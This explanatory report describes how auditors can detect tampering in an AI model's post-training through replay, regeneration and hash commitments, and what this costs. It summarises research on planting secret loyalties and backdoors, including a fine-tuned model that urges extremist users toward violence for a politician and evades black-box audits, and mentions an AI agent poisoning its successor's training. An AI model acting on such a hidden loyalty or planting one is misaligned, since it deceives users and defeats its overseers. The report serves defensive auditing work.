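# Re-running only the post-training of a frontier AI model to check for tampering

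## What post-training is and what running it again can show

A large language model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything after that, and has the model learn from example answers, judgements of which of two answers is better, and tasks that earn a reward. The model gets most of what it knows from pretraining, while post-training has more to do with how it behaves and what it aims at. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the purpose of post-training is to produce an assistant that acts on the values in the company's published constitution.

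An insider who wanted to change a model's aims would therefore have good reason to work on post-training. The particular worry is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a certain person or group. To look for such tampering, a separate team, the auditor, can take a copy of the pretrained model that it trusts, rerun only post-training from the original team's records, and compare the results. Skipping pretraining saves considerable time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and about 9 days of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

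### From base checkpoint to release

Post-training starts from the base checkpoint, the model's weights (its learned numbers) at the end of pretraining. Frontier companies publish little about the steps that follow, so the details have to come from open models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages that a team at Amazon ran on a public base checkpoint, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Each stage started from the weights the previous stage produced.

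Supervised fine-tuning comes first. It trains the base checkpoint on a file of example conversations, raising the probability that the model gives to the example answers, and produces a model that replies in a consistent format. Chang and colleagues used about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. They computed the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, only on the assistant's side of each conversation.

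Many pipelines then add preference training. Its input is a set of prompts, each with two responses and a label recording which response a person or a model judged better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights directly on these pairs and outputs the new weights. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO generates no new responses while it runs. To an auditor it therefore looks much like supervised fine-tuning, because its input is a fixed file. The alternative is to train a second model, called a reward model, on the labels so that it can score responses, and then use those scores in reinforcement learning.

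Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no example answers. The policy, which is the current version of the model being trained, produces several rollouts for each prompt. A rollout is one response, or a whole sequence of actions if the task involves an environment, which is a software world with tools, files, websites or simulated users. A reward model or another grader, such as a test suite or an AI judge with a rubric, scores each rollout, and training then updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. In their reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues drew 16 rollouts for each of 256 prompts, updated the weights twice on those 4,096 rollouts, and then drew new ones.

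This stage produces new weights and a large quantity of by-products. In the Amazon team's agent stages, the trainer received each rollout as a list of tokens, with a probability for every generated token, a reward and the reason the rollout ended. The team also kept a readable transcript, but only for inspection, because turning text back into tokens can give a different list from the one the policy produced. For the same reason, an auditor would want the original tokens rather than just the transcript.

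Developers choose which version of a model's weights to release. Chang and colleagues released the weights from iteration 29 of their last stage. Earlier, they had carried forward the fine-tuned model from step 3,799 because test scores had stopped improving, although that run continued past step 7,000.

Other pipelines are structured differently. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples, then 200,000 preference pairs, then 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning twice, and that the second fine-tuning used the best outputs of the model from the first round. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist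 models that served as teachers for the single model the company released. Repeated stages and teacher models make an audit longer. If an earlier stage produced the data for a second fine-tuning, auditors can't vouch for that data without checking the earlier stage. If a model had twelve teachers, they would also have to check how each teacher was trained.

### One update as a function

Whatever the shape of the pipeline, a reinforcement-learning stage consists of one operation, repeated:

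new training state = F(old training state, rollouts, recorded log-probabilities, rewards, settings)

The training state is everything needed to continue the run exactly: the weights, the optimizer's running values, the position in the schedule and in the data, and the state of the random-number generator. The settings include the learning rate and the rule for combining the losses of many tokens. F is the trainer's code. For supervised fine-tuning or DPO, F is simpler and takes a batch of examples or labelled pairs instead of rollouts, log-probabilities and rewards.

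The auditor needs the recorded log-probabilities even though it has the weights. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it produced. The program that samples rollouts and the program that updates weights are usually different, and they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. In two of their stages, Chang and colleagues sampled mostly in 8-bit arithmetic and trained in 16-bit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average gap of 0.0085 per token between sampling and training, even after the team had aligned several other details of the two programs. Many recipes correct for the gap by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. A gap of 0.0085 changes that ratio by a little under one percent, so an auditor who substituted the trainer's values for the sampler's would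 get a slightly different update every time.

A toy run makes the function concrete. Suppose the policy has a single weight, w, and sees a single prompt, in which a user asks which of two firms made the better bid. It can give response A, a fair comparison, or response B, which favours one firm whatever the bids contain. The probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so at w = 0 the two are equally likely. Each update uses two rollouts and follows this rule:

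new w = w + 2 × average of (advantage × ratio × slope)

The 2 is the learning rate. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the mean reward of the pair. Chang and colleagues used the same formula to train their model to search the web. The ratio is the correction just described, and it equals 1 here because the toy's sampler and trainer give each response the same probability. The slope is the rate at which the response's log-probability rises with w, which is 1 − p for A and −p for B.

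In the first update, the policy produces one A and one B, and an honest grader gives them 1 and 0. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, both slopes have size 0.5, and the average is 0.25, so w rises from 0 to 0.5. In the second update, both rollouts happen to be A, so they earn the same reward, the advantages are zero, and w does not change. The third update is like the first and raises w to 1.0, where the policy gives the fair answer about 73 percent of the time.

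| Update | Rollouts | Recorded log-probabilities | Honest rewards | w afterwards | Altered rewards | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | −0.693, −0.693 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A, A | −0.474, −0.474 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A, B | −0.474, −0.974 | 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0, 1 | 0.0 |

The last two columns show the same run with an insider who swaps the rewards in the third update. The weight falls back to 0, and the policy gives the slanted answer half the time.

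### Replay and regeneration

An auditor can check such a record in two ways. One is replay from logged inputs, which means putting the recorded rollouts, log-probabilities, rewards and settings through F again and comparing the resulting training state with the original. The auditor doesn't need to sample anything, because the rollouts are already recorded as lists of tokens, so it doesn't matter if the policy would answer differently today or a website it visited has since changed. The result can match the original bit for bit, provided the auditor's machines do the arithmetic in the same order, which takes some care on GPUs.

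In regeneration, the auditor produces the inputs again by sampling from the policy, running the graders, or restarting the environment, then compares them with the record. The auditor often can't expect an exact match. If the auditor samples the third update of the toy run again, the policy may well produce two As, and that mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. Graders can vary too. A test suite should return the same verdict on the same code, but Chang and colleagues found that the AI judge in their search stage did not always give the same verdict on the same answer.

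Replay can be exact but checks only the arithmetic, while re-running the steps that produced the inputs gives evidence of where they came from, though that evidence is usually statistical. The toy run shows why an auditor needs both. Suppose the insider swaps the rewards and the log contains the swapped values. Replay takes w from 0.5 to 0.0, exactly as in the original run, so it does not detect the swap. Running the grader again on the two logged rollouts gives 1 and 0 where the log has 0 and 1, which reveals the tampering.

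If the insider instead leaves the rewards alone and overwrites the final weight with 0.0, the grader's scores all check out, but replay produces 1.0. The same mismatch appears if the insider trains on swapped rewards and then edits the log to look honest. The main value of replay seems to be that an insider who wants to pass it has little choice but to keep the false inputs in the log, where somebody can examine them. That examination is still needed because replay by itself cannot tell a good reward from a bad one.

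Someone could still hide tampering by rewriting the log and the weights together so that they agree. Commitments made with cryptographic hashes guard against this. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated string, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same string. A commitment is a hash that the original team publishes or deposits with an outsider early on. If the team in the toy example had deposited a hash of each update's record as soon as the update finished, a record rewritten later would not match its hash. A commitment can't reveal that a record was already false when the team hashed it.

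### Who might tamper, and with what

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state, a company or one of the developer's own executives. A summary of the same work, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose, which distinguishes it from accidents of training. The loyalty can be narrow, with a fixed trigger and a fixed action, or broad, with the model judging when and how to help its principal. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties, but according to the summary, it is an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones.

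The attacker could be an employee, an intruder, or an AI agent that works on training its successor. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, names all three in its note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) and allows for combinations of them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) singles out executives among the employees, because senior people can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. An audit is therefore a weak check if the auditor reports to the person under suspicion or hands the re-run to the same AI agents that did the original work.

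The obvious alternative is to test the finished model, but such testing has a poor record against narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted one in small open models. Questioning the models mostly failed to reveal it, while an AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out poisoned examples. What a re-run can add depends on which part of the process the attacker tampered with.

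Replay produces different weights if poisoned examples were used in training but left out of the log. If the log includes them, replay rebuilds the poisoned model, so the auditor has to check where each example came from. For public datasets like the Amazon team's, that can mean downloading them again and comparing. For answers that another model wrote, it means generating them again with that model. Lamerton and Roger found that reading the examples helps, but Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked.

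Replay does not detect altered rewards, as in the toy run, but the auditor can find them by running a trusted copy of the grader. This works only if the grader is sound. A reward model trained on corrupted labels will give the same corrupted score on every run, so the auditor would have to check the labels. Human labelling cannot be repeated exactly, so the auditor can only collect new judgements and see whether they differ from the original labels by more than people normally differ from each other.

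Malicious training code is a change to F. If the auditor replays post-training with the original team's program, the replay includes the same change and the results match. The auditor therefore needs to build its own trainer from source code that other people have reviewed. A hidden change in the original team's program then makes the two results differ. A malicious line in the reviewed source code would still go undetected if the reviewers missed it.

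Settings are easy to overlook. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) followed the post-training recipe of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, using a fixed version of the institute's code. That version averaged the loss by default, whereas the institute's own logged run had summed it. No one had tampered with anything, but the example shows that a code version does not determine every setting. Replay will generally fail if the log contains a false entry, but not if an accurately logged setting was chosen for a bad reason. Similarly, an insider deciding which checkpoint to carry forward could choose whichever of several honestly trained candidates suits the principal, and the re-run would reproduce it.

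Replay is best at catching direct changes to the weights, because no recorded training leads to the altered values. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits fairly easy to spot even without replay, since they make the model's loss jump. They worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one, and they propose signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at every stage. A swap can also happen after release. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies did not yet reliably prevent this, so the auditor has to compare the result of the replay with the weights that are serving users. Replay cannot detect a loyalty that was already in the base checkpoint, because both the original run and the replay start from it.

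## Whether checking post-training alone is enough, and what it costs

One reason to check only post-training is the assumption that an insider would tamper there rather than in pretraining. The other is that repeating post-training costs much less than repeating all of training. That was clearly true in 2024, but it has become less obvious as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

### Why an insider would choose post-training

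An insider can shape a model's behaviour more directly through post-training than through pretraining data, because in post-training they can write examples of exactly the behaviour they want, in the same chat format that users will see. Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about "sophisticated loyalties", where a model schemes for its principal across many situations without needing a trigger. They think it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could produce such a loyalty, because doing so may require more precise changes to behaviour than this indirect method allows. They judged in mid-2026 that models were not yet capable of this kind of scheming but might be soon.

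Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into a pretraining set. Post-training data mostly passes through employees and contractors, so tampering with it usually takes an insider or someone who has broken in. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies are well aware of the risk to pretraining data but may underestimate the risk to post-training data.

An insider also has a reason to wait until post-training to plant a loyalty, because it then has less training left to survive, and none if it is planted in the last stage. But the insider can't be sure which stage is last, since companies keep updating models after release.

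The insider can also talk to the assistant that fine-tuning produces, notice where the planted behaviour appears by mistake, and add examples to correct it. During pretraining there is no assistant to talk to, and a run takes weeks. An insider could rehearse on a smaller model, but the result might not carry over to the large one.

Finally, post-training involves much less data to examine. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports a pretraining set of 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For a successor, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes 85,000 prompts and about 1,800 environments for training the model as an agent. The rollouts contain far more text than the prompts, but a team of reviewers could at least read every prompt.

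### A loyalty planted by fine-tuning

The study by Lamerton and Roger is the most direct test of this kind of attack. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open Chinese model, at sizes of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The principal was a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act, even with violence or sabotage. In all other conversations it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

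The training file held 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the model encouraged the extremist. In others it refused, either because the user did not meet the condition or because the extremist favoured a different politician. Lamerton and Roger also penalised the model for drifting from its original answers on ordinary chats, so that the fine-tuning would leave few traces elsewhere.

At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the test conversations designed to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of conversations where the user did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 percent of those with the wrong politician. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without the refusals had much higher error rates, at 22 and 19 percent. This supports the point about seeing the model respond, because an insider who tests the model would notice these mistakes and could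 remove most of them by adding refusals.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from the outside, giving the auditor more information at each of five levels. They tried five questioning techniques, including asking the model outright, writing the start of its answer for it, and having it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique got 30 responses from each model at each level. When the auditor didn't have the politician's name, no technique found the loyalty in any model, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would set it off. When the auditor had the name, direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model worked best, revealing the loyalty in 17 percent of responses. Nine of the twenty combinations of technique and model still found nothing.

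They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model. It could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones until it had both the name and the condition. With both, people reading the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of the conversations with the three main models. But the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, apparently because a weak model will help with almost anything. An auditor therefore has to try other politicians' names too, to see whether the suspected one stands out.

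Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, so that 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the file was poisoned. Models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty in 55 to 65 percent of the relevant test conversations. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5 percent mixture, three of five in the 6.25 percent mixture and one of three in the 3.125 percent mixture.

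These numbers are small, and an assistant urging political violence is about the easiest kind of poisoned data to spot. Lamerton and Roger warn that such a monitor might miss subtler data entirely. But one real hit is enough to start an investigation, and a monitor with two false alarms per hit is still quite usable.

Replay complements this kind of reading by confirming that the file the monitor reads is the one that trained the model. With both checks in place, a careful insider has to make poisoned data that the monitor would read without flagging.

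### Poison in the pretraining data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a model's pretraining took a nearly constant number of documents across the model sizes they tested. People had assumed it would take a fixed percentage of the data, which for a frontier model would be an enormous amount of text. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, so that the model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

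The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data in two other experiments. One used a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger followed them.

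This weakens the case for the partial check, since an attacker with very modest means could tamper with pretraining. But it also strengthens the argument about the size of the data. To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents in a random sample, an auditor has to read about 1.2 percent of the data, whatever its total size. For the 2.3 million fine-tuning examples of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, that is about 28,000 examples, which an AI monitor could read easily. For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining set, it is nearly 180 billion tokens, and the monitor would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

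It is less clear what the result means for loyalties, because writing gibberish after a fixed phrase is a very simple behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same method they had used for the loyalty. The backdoor worked every time after about 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the whole file of about 60,000 to reach 70 percent. A behaviour that depends on who the user is and whom they support seems to take far more poisoned data, and a broad loyalty would presumably take even more.

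The number of documents alone doesn't rule out tampering through pretraining, however. If 60,000 poisoned documents were as long as the ones Souly and colleagues used, they would make up about 0.0007 percent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining set. An insider with access to the data could add that many without making it noticeably larger. Banerjee and Aarne give a better reason for doubt when they argue that pretraining is a clumsy way to produce precise behaviour. But that isn't an experimental result, and none of these experiments planted a loyalty in pretraining and followed it through a full post-training.

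A planted behaviour also has to survive that post-training, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024), the best-known study, showed that backdoors can persist through safety training. It also showed that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it, can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In the German experiment, however, the backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they had too few cases to explain why.

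An auditor cannot rely on post-training to remove tampering from the base checkpoint, and a re-run only repeats the same updates, so it won't remove anything the original run left in place. Present evidence suggests that an attacker is more likely to instil a complicated loyalty during post-training, but could still practically plant a simple trigger during pretraining.

### Post-training's share of the compute

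In 2024, re-running only the post-training would have saved nearly all the compute of a full re-run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour), and post-training used only 5,000 of them, or about 0.2 percent. The report's cost table does not include the training of DeepSeek's R1 models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

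A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* put the post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models from the same base checkpoint, in fields such as mathematics, programming and search. The specialists then wrote training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further reinforcement-learning steps. In an experiment reported in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), a single such step on V3.2 took 512 AI chips about 50 minutes, or 427 chip-hours. Twelve steps at that rate would use more chip-hours than all of V3's post-training, although the chips are of a different make.

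Estimates for other companies are mostly lower. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), the analysts Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training compute was around 5 percent of pretraining compute for Qwen, and probably under 5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. They expected these shares to rise. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly describes reinforcement learning as a small fraction of training cost in the early days of o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, but says there is little data on how it scales.

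Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is at the other extreme. It built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85 percent of the total compute went into Cursor's own training. If that is right, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot had used to make Kimi K2.5.

Not all of the 85 percent is post-training in the usual sense, though. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the previous version, describes continued pretraining on a large body of code before reinforcement learning began. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also mentions continued pretraining but does not give its share of the compute. This makes little difference to an auditor who trusts Kimi K2.5 as the starting point, because they would need to check everything Cursor did afterwards.

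| Model | Reported or estimated post-training compute |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 0.2% of all training |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Probably under 5% of pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | More than 10% of pretraining |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | 85% of all training, including continued pretraining |

So there is no typical share that an auditor could use for planning, and the figures for the most capable models are not public.

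### Experiments that need no replay

Companies spend a lot of compute on work that never reaches the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on final training runs, including both pretraining and post-training, with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI, and 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to work such as small-scale trials, synthetic data and unreleased models.

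An auditor can skip the training runs that a developer discarded. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of Olmo 3's post-training several times to find good settings, so the nine days they report include discarded runs. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs took about 36,900 GPU-hours in total, but an auditor would need to replay only the chosen one, which took about 9,200.

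There are two exceptions. The auditor still needs the losing runs' test results to check that the original team had an honest reason for its choice. Some of the work that Denain and Wu count outside the final run, such as generating synthetic data, also affects the released model and needs checking. DeepSeek's specialists, for example, generated such data on a large scale.

### Cost per token

Generating rollouts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and replaying the training from logged inputs doesn't require generating them again.

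Let P be the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for any one token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. For example, Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Generating a token takes one pass through the model, which requires roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, or 2P operations.

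Re-scoring a token also takes about 2P. To re-score a logged rollout, the auditor feeds it back into the policy and computes each token's log-probability, without sampling anything new. Training on a token takes about 6P, with 2P for the forward pass and about 4P for the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. These figures exclude the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which becomes significant in very long rollouts.

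By this count, generation is only a quarter of the 8P operations that the original run performs for each token, but it takes much more than a quarter of the GPU time. The policy writes one token at a time, since each depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPUs have to fetch the weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Rollouts processed together can share each fetch, but some run long after the others have finished, and some have to wait for a tool to respond. Cursor notes that rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, a rollout of 200,000 tokens takes more than an hour.

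Re-scoring and training don't have this problem because the whole rollout is available from the start, so the GPUs can process thousands of tokens each time they fetch the weights.

Denain and Wu assume that GPUs reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and fine-tuning, but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, because so much of it is generation. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 percent. Suppose training and re-scoring run at 25 percent of peak, and reinforcement learning as a whole at 10 percent. The 8P operations then take as long as 80P would at full speed. Training and re-scoring account for 24P of that, which leaves 56P for generation. Generation performs only 2P operations in that time, so it runs at about 3.6 percent of peak.

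The table applies this to a model with 32 billion active parameters, using Nvidia's H800 GPU.

| Task | Operations per token | Share of peak speed | GPU-hours per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 2P = 64 billion | 3.6% | 503 |
| Re-scoring | 2P = 64 billion | 25% | 72 |
| Training | 6P = 192 billion | 25% | 216 |

The original run takes 719 GPU-hours per billion tokens, and generation accounts for 70 percent of that. Replaying the weight updates takes 216 GPU-hours, and re-scoring every rollout as well brings the total to 288, or 40 percent of the original. Re-scoring checks whether the logged tokens could plausibly have come from the policy, and it takes a seventh of the GPU-hours used to generate them. An auditor could also regenerate 1 percent of the rollouts for about 5 more GPU-hours.

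The result depends heavily on the assumed speeds. If reinforcement learning runs at 5 percent of peak, the replay takes 15 percent as much computing time as the original run, and at 20 percent of peak it takes 60 percent as much. Making the arithmetic repeat exactly would slow the auditor down further. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO involve no generation, so replaying them takes about as much computing time as the original run did. That may not matter much where reinforcement learning takes up most of the time. For a 9-billion-parameter search agent, *Glasseek* (2026) reports about 240 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning, though the latter involved only 12,800 rollouts.

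GPU-hours also leave out the cost of environments. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's training run used CPUs in four regions, and its system can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in a single cluster. Long coding rollouts were so expensive to repeat that Cursor saved snapshots of them in progress to avoid starting over after a crash. An auditor who replays from the log doesn't need any of those machines.

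### When the partial check is a good bargain

If post-training a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 costs 10 percent as much as pretraining it, and a replay costs 30 percent of the original post-training, as in the example above, the auditor pays about 3 percent of what pretraining cost. Repeating pretraining as well would cost more than thirty times as much as the replay alone. Even if the 30 percent estimate is badly off, replaying only post-training is still far cheaper.

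For a model like Composer 2.5, the saving is much smaller. With 15 units of compute in the base and 85 in later training, the replay would take about 26 units and repeating everything about 41, so skipping the base saves little more than a third. The true saving is probably smaller, because continued pretraining involves no generation that the replay could skip.

Auditors also need complete records to keep the compute required for a check low. To keep large runs going, Cursor's system can replace the trainer's code during a run, and it updates the policy's weights in the middle of rollouts. An auditor therefore needs to know which code ran at each step and which weights produced each token. If a log leaves out the rollouts, the auditor has to generate them again, which is the most compute-intensive step, and can no longer make an exact comparison.

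Checking only post-training makes more sense when several releases share one base checkpoint. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. A company in that position could pay once to check the base and then pay only to check post-training at each release. The check of the base would need to be thorough, because a loyalty missed there could carry over into every model built on it.

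Checking only post-training suits a search for loyalties that depend on who the user is and what they want, because those seem to need many carefully designed examples, and post-training is the natural place to put them. It is a poor defence against a simple trigger, which an attacker might plant with a few hundred pretraining documents. A company that builds on another developer's base model may have no pretraining records to check, so re-running post-training may be the most it can do. In that case, it should be no more confident in the result than it is in the base model.

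## Establishing that the base checkpoint can be trusted

An auditor who re-runs only post-training starts from the base checkpoint and inherits any tampering already in it. They first need to know how strong the evidence is that the checkpoint can be trusted. A company could call a checkpoint "verified" because its hash matches or because somebody replayed every step of pretraining, and these support very different conclusions.

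### What "verified" can mean

| Evidence about the base checkpoint | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches a hash deposited when pretraining ended | Later edits to the file | Anything that happened during pretraining |
| Records show who has held the file since then | An unnoticed swap on the way to post-training, if the records are honest | Anything that happened during pretraining |
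| The original team recorded the pretraining data and screened it | Poisoned data that the screening recognises | Subtle poison, or data that the team used but did not record |
| An auditor replayed a sample of pretraining steps | Most tampering that affects many steps | Tampering confined to a few steps |
| Auditors replayed every step | Any departure from the declared data, code and settings | Harmful content in the declared data, code or settings |

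A hash takes almost no effort to produce, but the original team should deposit it as soon as pretraining ends. If the team waits a week, an insider has a week to edit the weights first. The hash should also cover the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, because the same weights behave differently with a different tokenizer.

If post-training began from a file other than the base checkpoint, replay would reveal the swap because the logged updates would lead to different weights. Custody records are therefore more useful for finding out when the swap happened and who could have made it than for detecting it.

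In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that, before training starts, the trainer publish a commitment covering the training specification, the initial weights and the dataset. They hash the dataset as a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of individual items into one short string, so the trainer can later prove that a particular document was in the dataset without revealing the others.

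However, a record of the data does not prove that the model was trained on it. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that even publishing all of an open model's code, data and logs does not prove that the released weights came from them.

Replay closes that gap, but replaying only a sample of steps can miss a careful attacker's changes. Suppose an auditor replays 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random. If an insider added undisclosed documents to 250 different steps, the auditor has a 92 percent chance of replaying at least one of them. If the insider instead overwrote the weights once, between two steps, the auditor has a 1 percent chance of catching it.

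Replaying every step removes this problem, but the auditor still needs to screen the data.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on what they want to claim. A hash from the right moment is enough to support a claim that nobody tampered with the model after pretraining. To claim that the model has no secret loyalty at all, the auditor would also need the evidence in the last row of the table and good screening.

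### OPEN-1B: a pretraining run that anyone can replay

Full replay of pretraining is possible today for a small model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that the company Gensyn built so that outsiders could recompute any pretraining step and get exactly the same bits. Gensyn released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and an audit program that runs on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips.

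The main obstacle was rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split it differently. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every chip. It also standardizes smaller details, such as whether a multiplication followed by an addition rounds once or twice.

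Random numbers caused a similar problem, because different chips produce different sequences from the same seed. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The thousandth number is therefore the same on every machine, however many processors share the work.

The order of the training data usually depends on how many GPUs are in the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues instead defined a single stream of text, determined by the seed and the list of data files, and cut it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. The GPUs read the windows in turn. A larger cluster changes which GPU reads a given window, but each training step still uses the same windows.

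After every step, the cluster hashed its data batches, weights, optimizer values and gradients (the computed direction of change for each weight). An auditor's replay has to produce the same hash. The original cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each, and in the main phase each GPU processed six small batches per step. An auditor with a single device does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. Load the nearest earlier checkpoint, restore the position in the data stream, and replay forward to the step in question.
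2. Compute the gradients for the first GPU's six batches and average them.
3. Do the same for the other seven GPUs of that machine, adding each result to a running total, then average over the eight.
4. Repeat this for the other machines, and add up the machines' results in the order the cluster used: first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, then the first two pairs together, then the last pair.
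5. Average the total, update the weights, and compare the hash of the new state with the published one.

CPUs and GPUs can round a division differently, so the cluster and the auditor both compute averages by multiplying by a precomputed reciprocal instead of dividing.

Pretraining took 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens, over 27.8 days of active training. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each restart repeated some steps, which let the team check that the hashes were the same both times.

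At the per-GPU speed the team measured, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step from the main phase and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to share the work. Each stretch of 100 steps starts from a saved checkpoint, so about 810 auditors with one H100 each could cover the run in a day or two.

Reproducibility made training much slower. PyTorch, the standard training software, ran the same architecture 6.8 times as fast on one machine and 5.2 times as fast on six. These figures exclude hashing, which added about six seconds to each step and widens the gap on six machines to about 6.7 times. OPEN-1B also used 8-bit arithmetic to save time, while PyTorch used 16-bit. With both in 16-bit, PyTorch was 12 times as fast on one machine.

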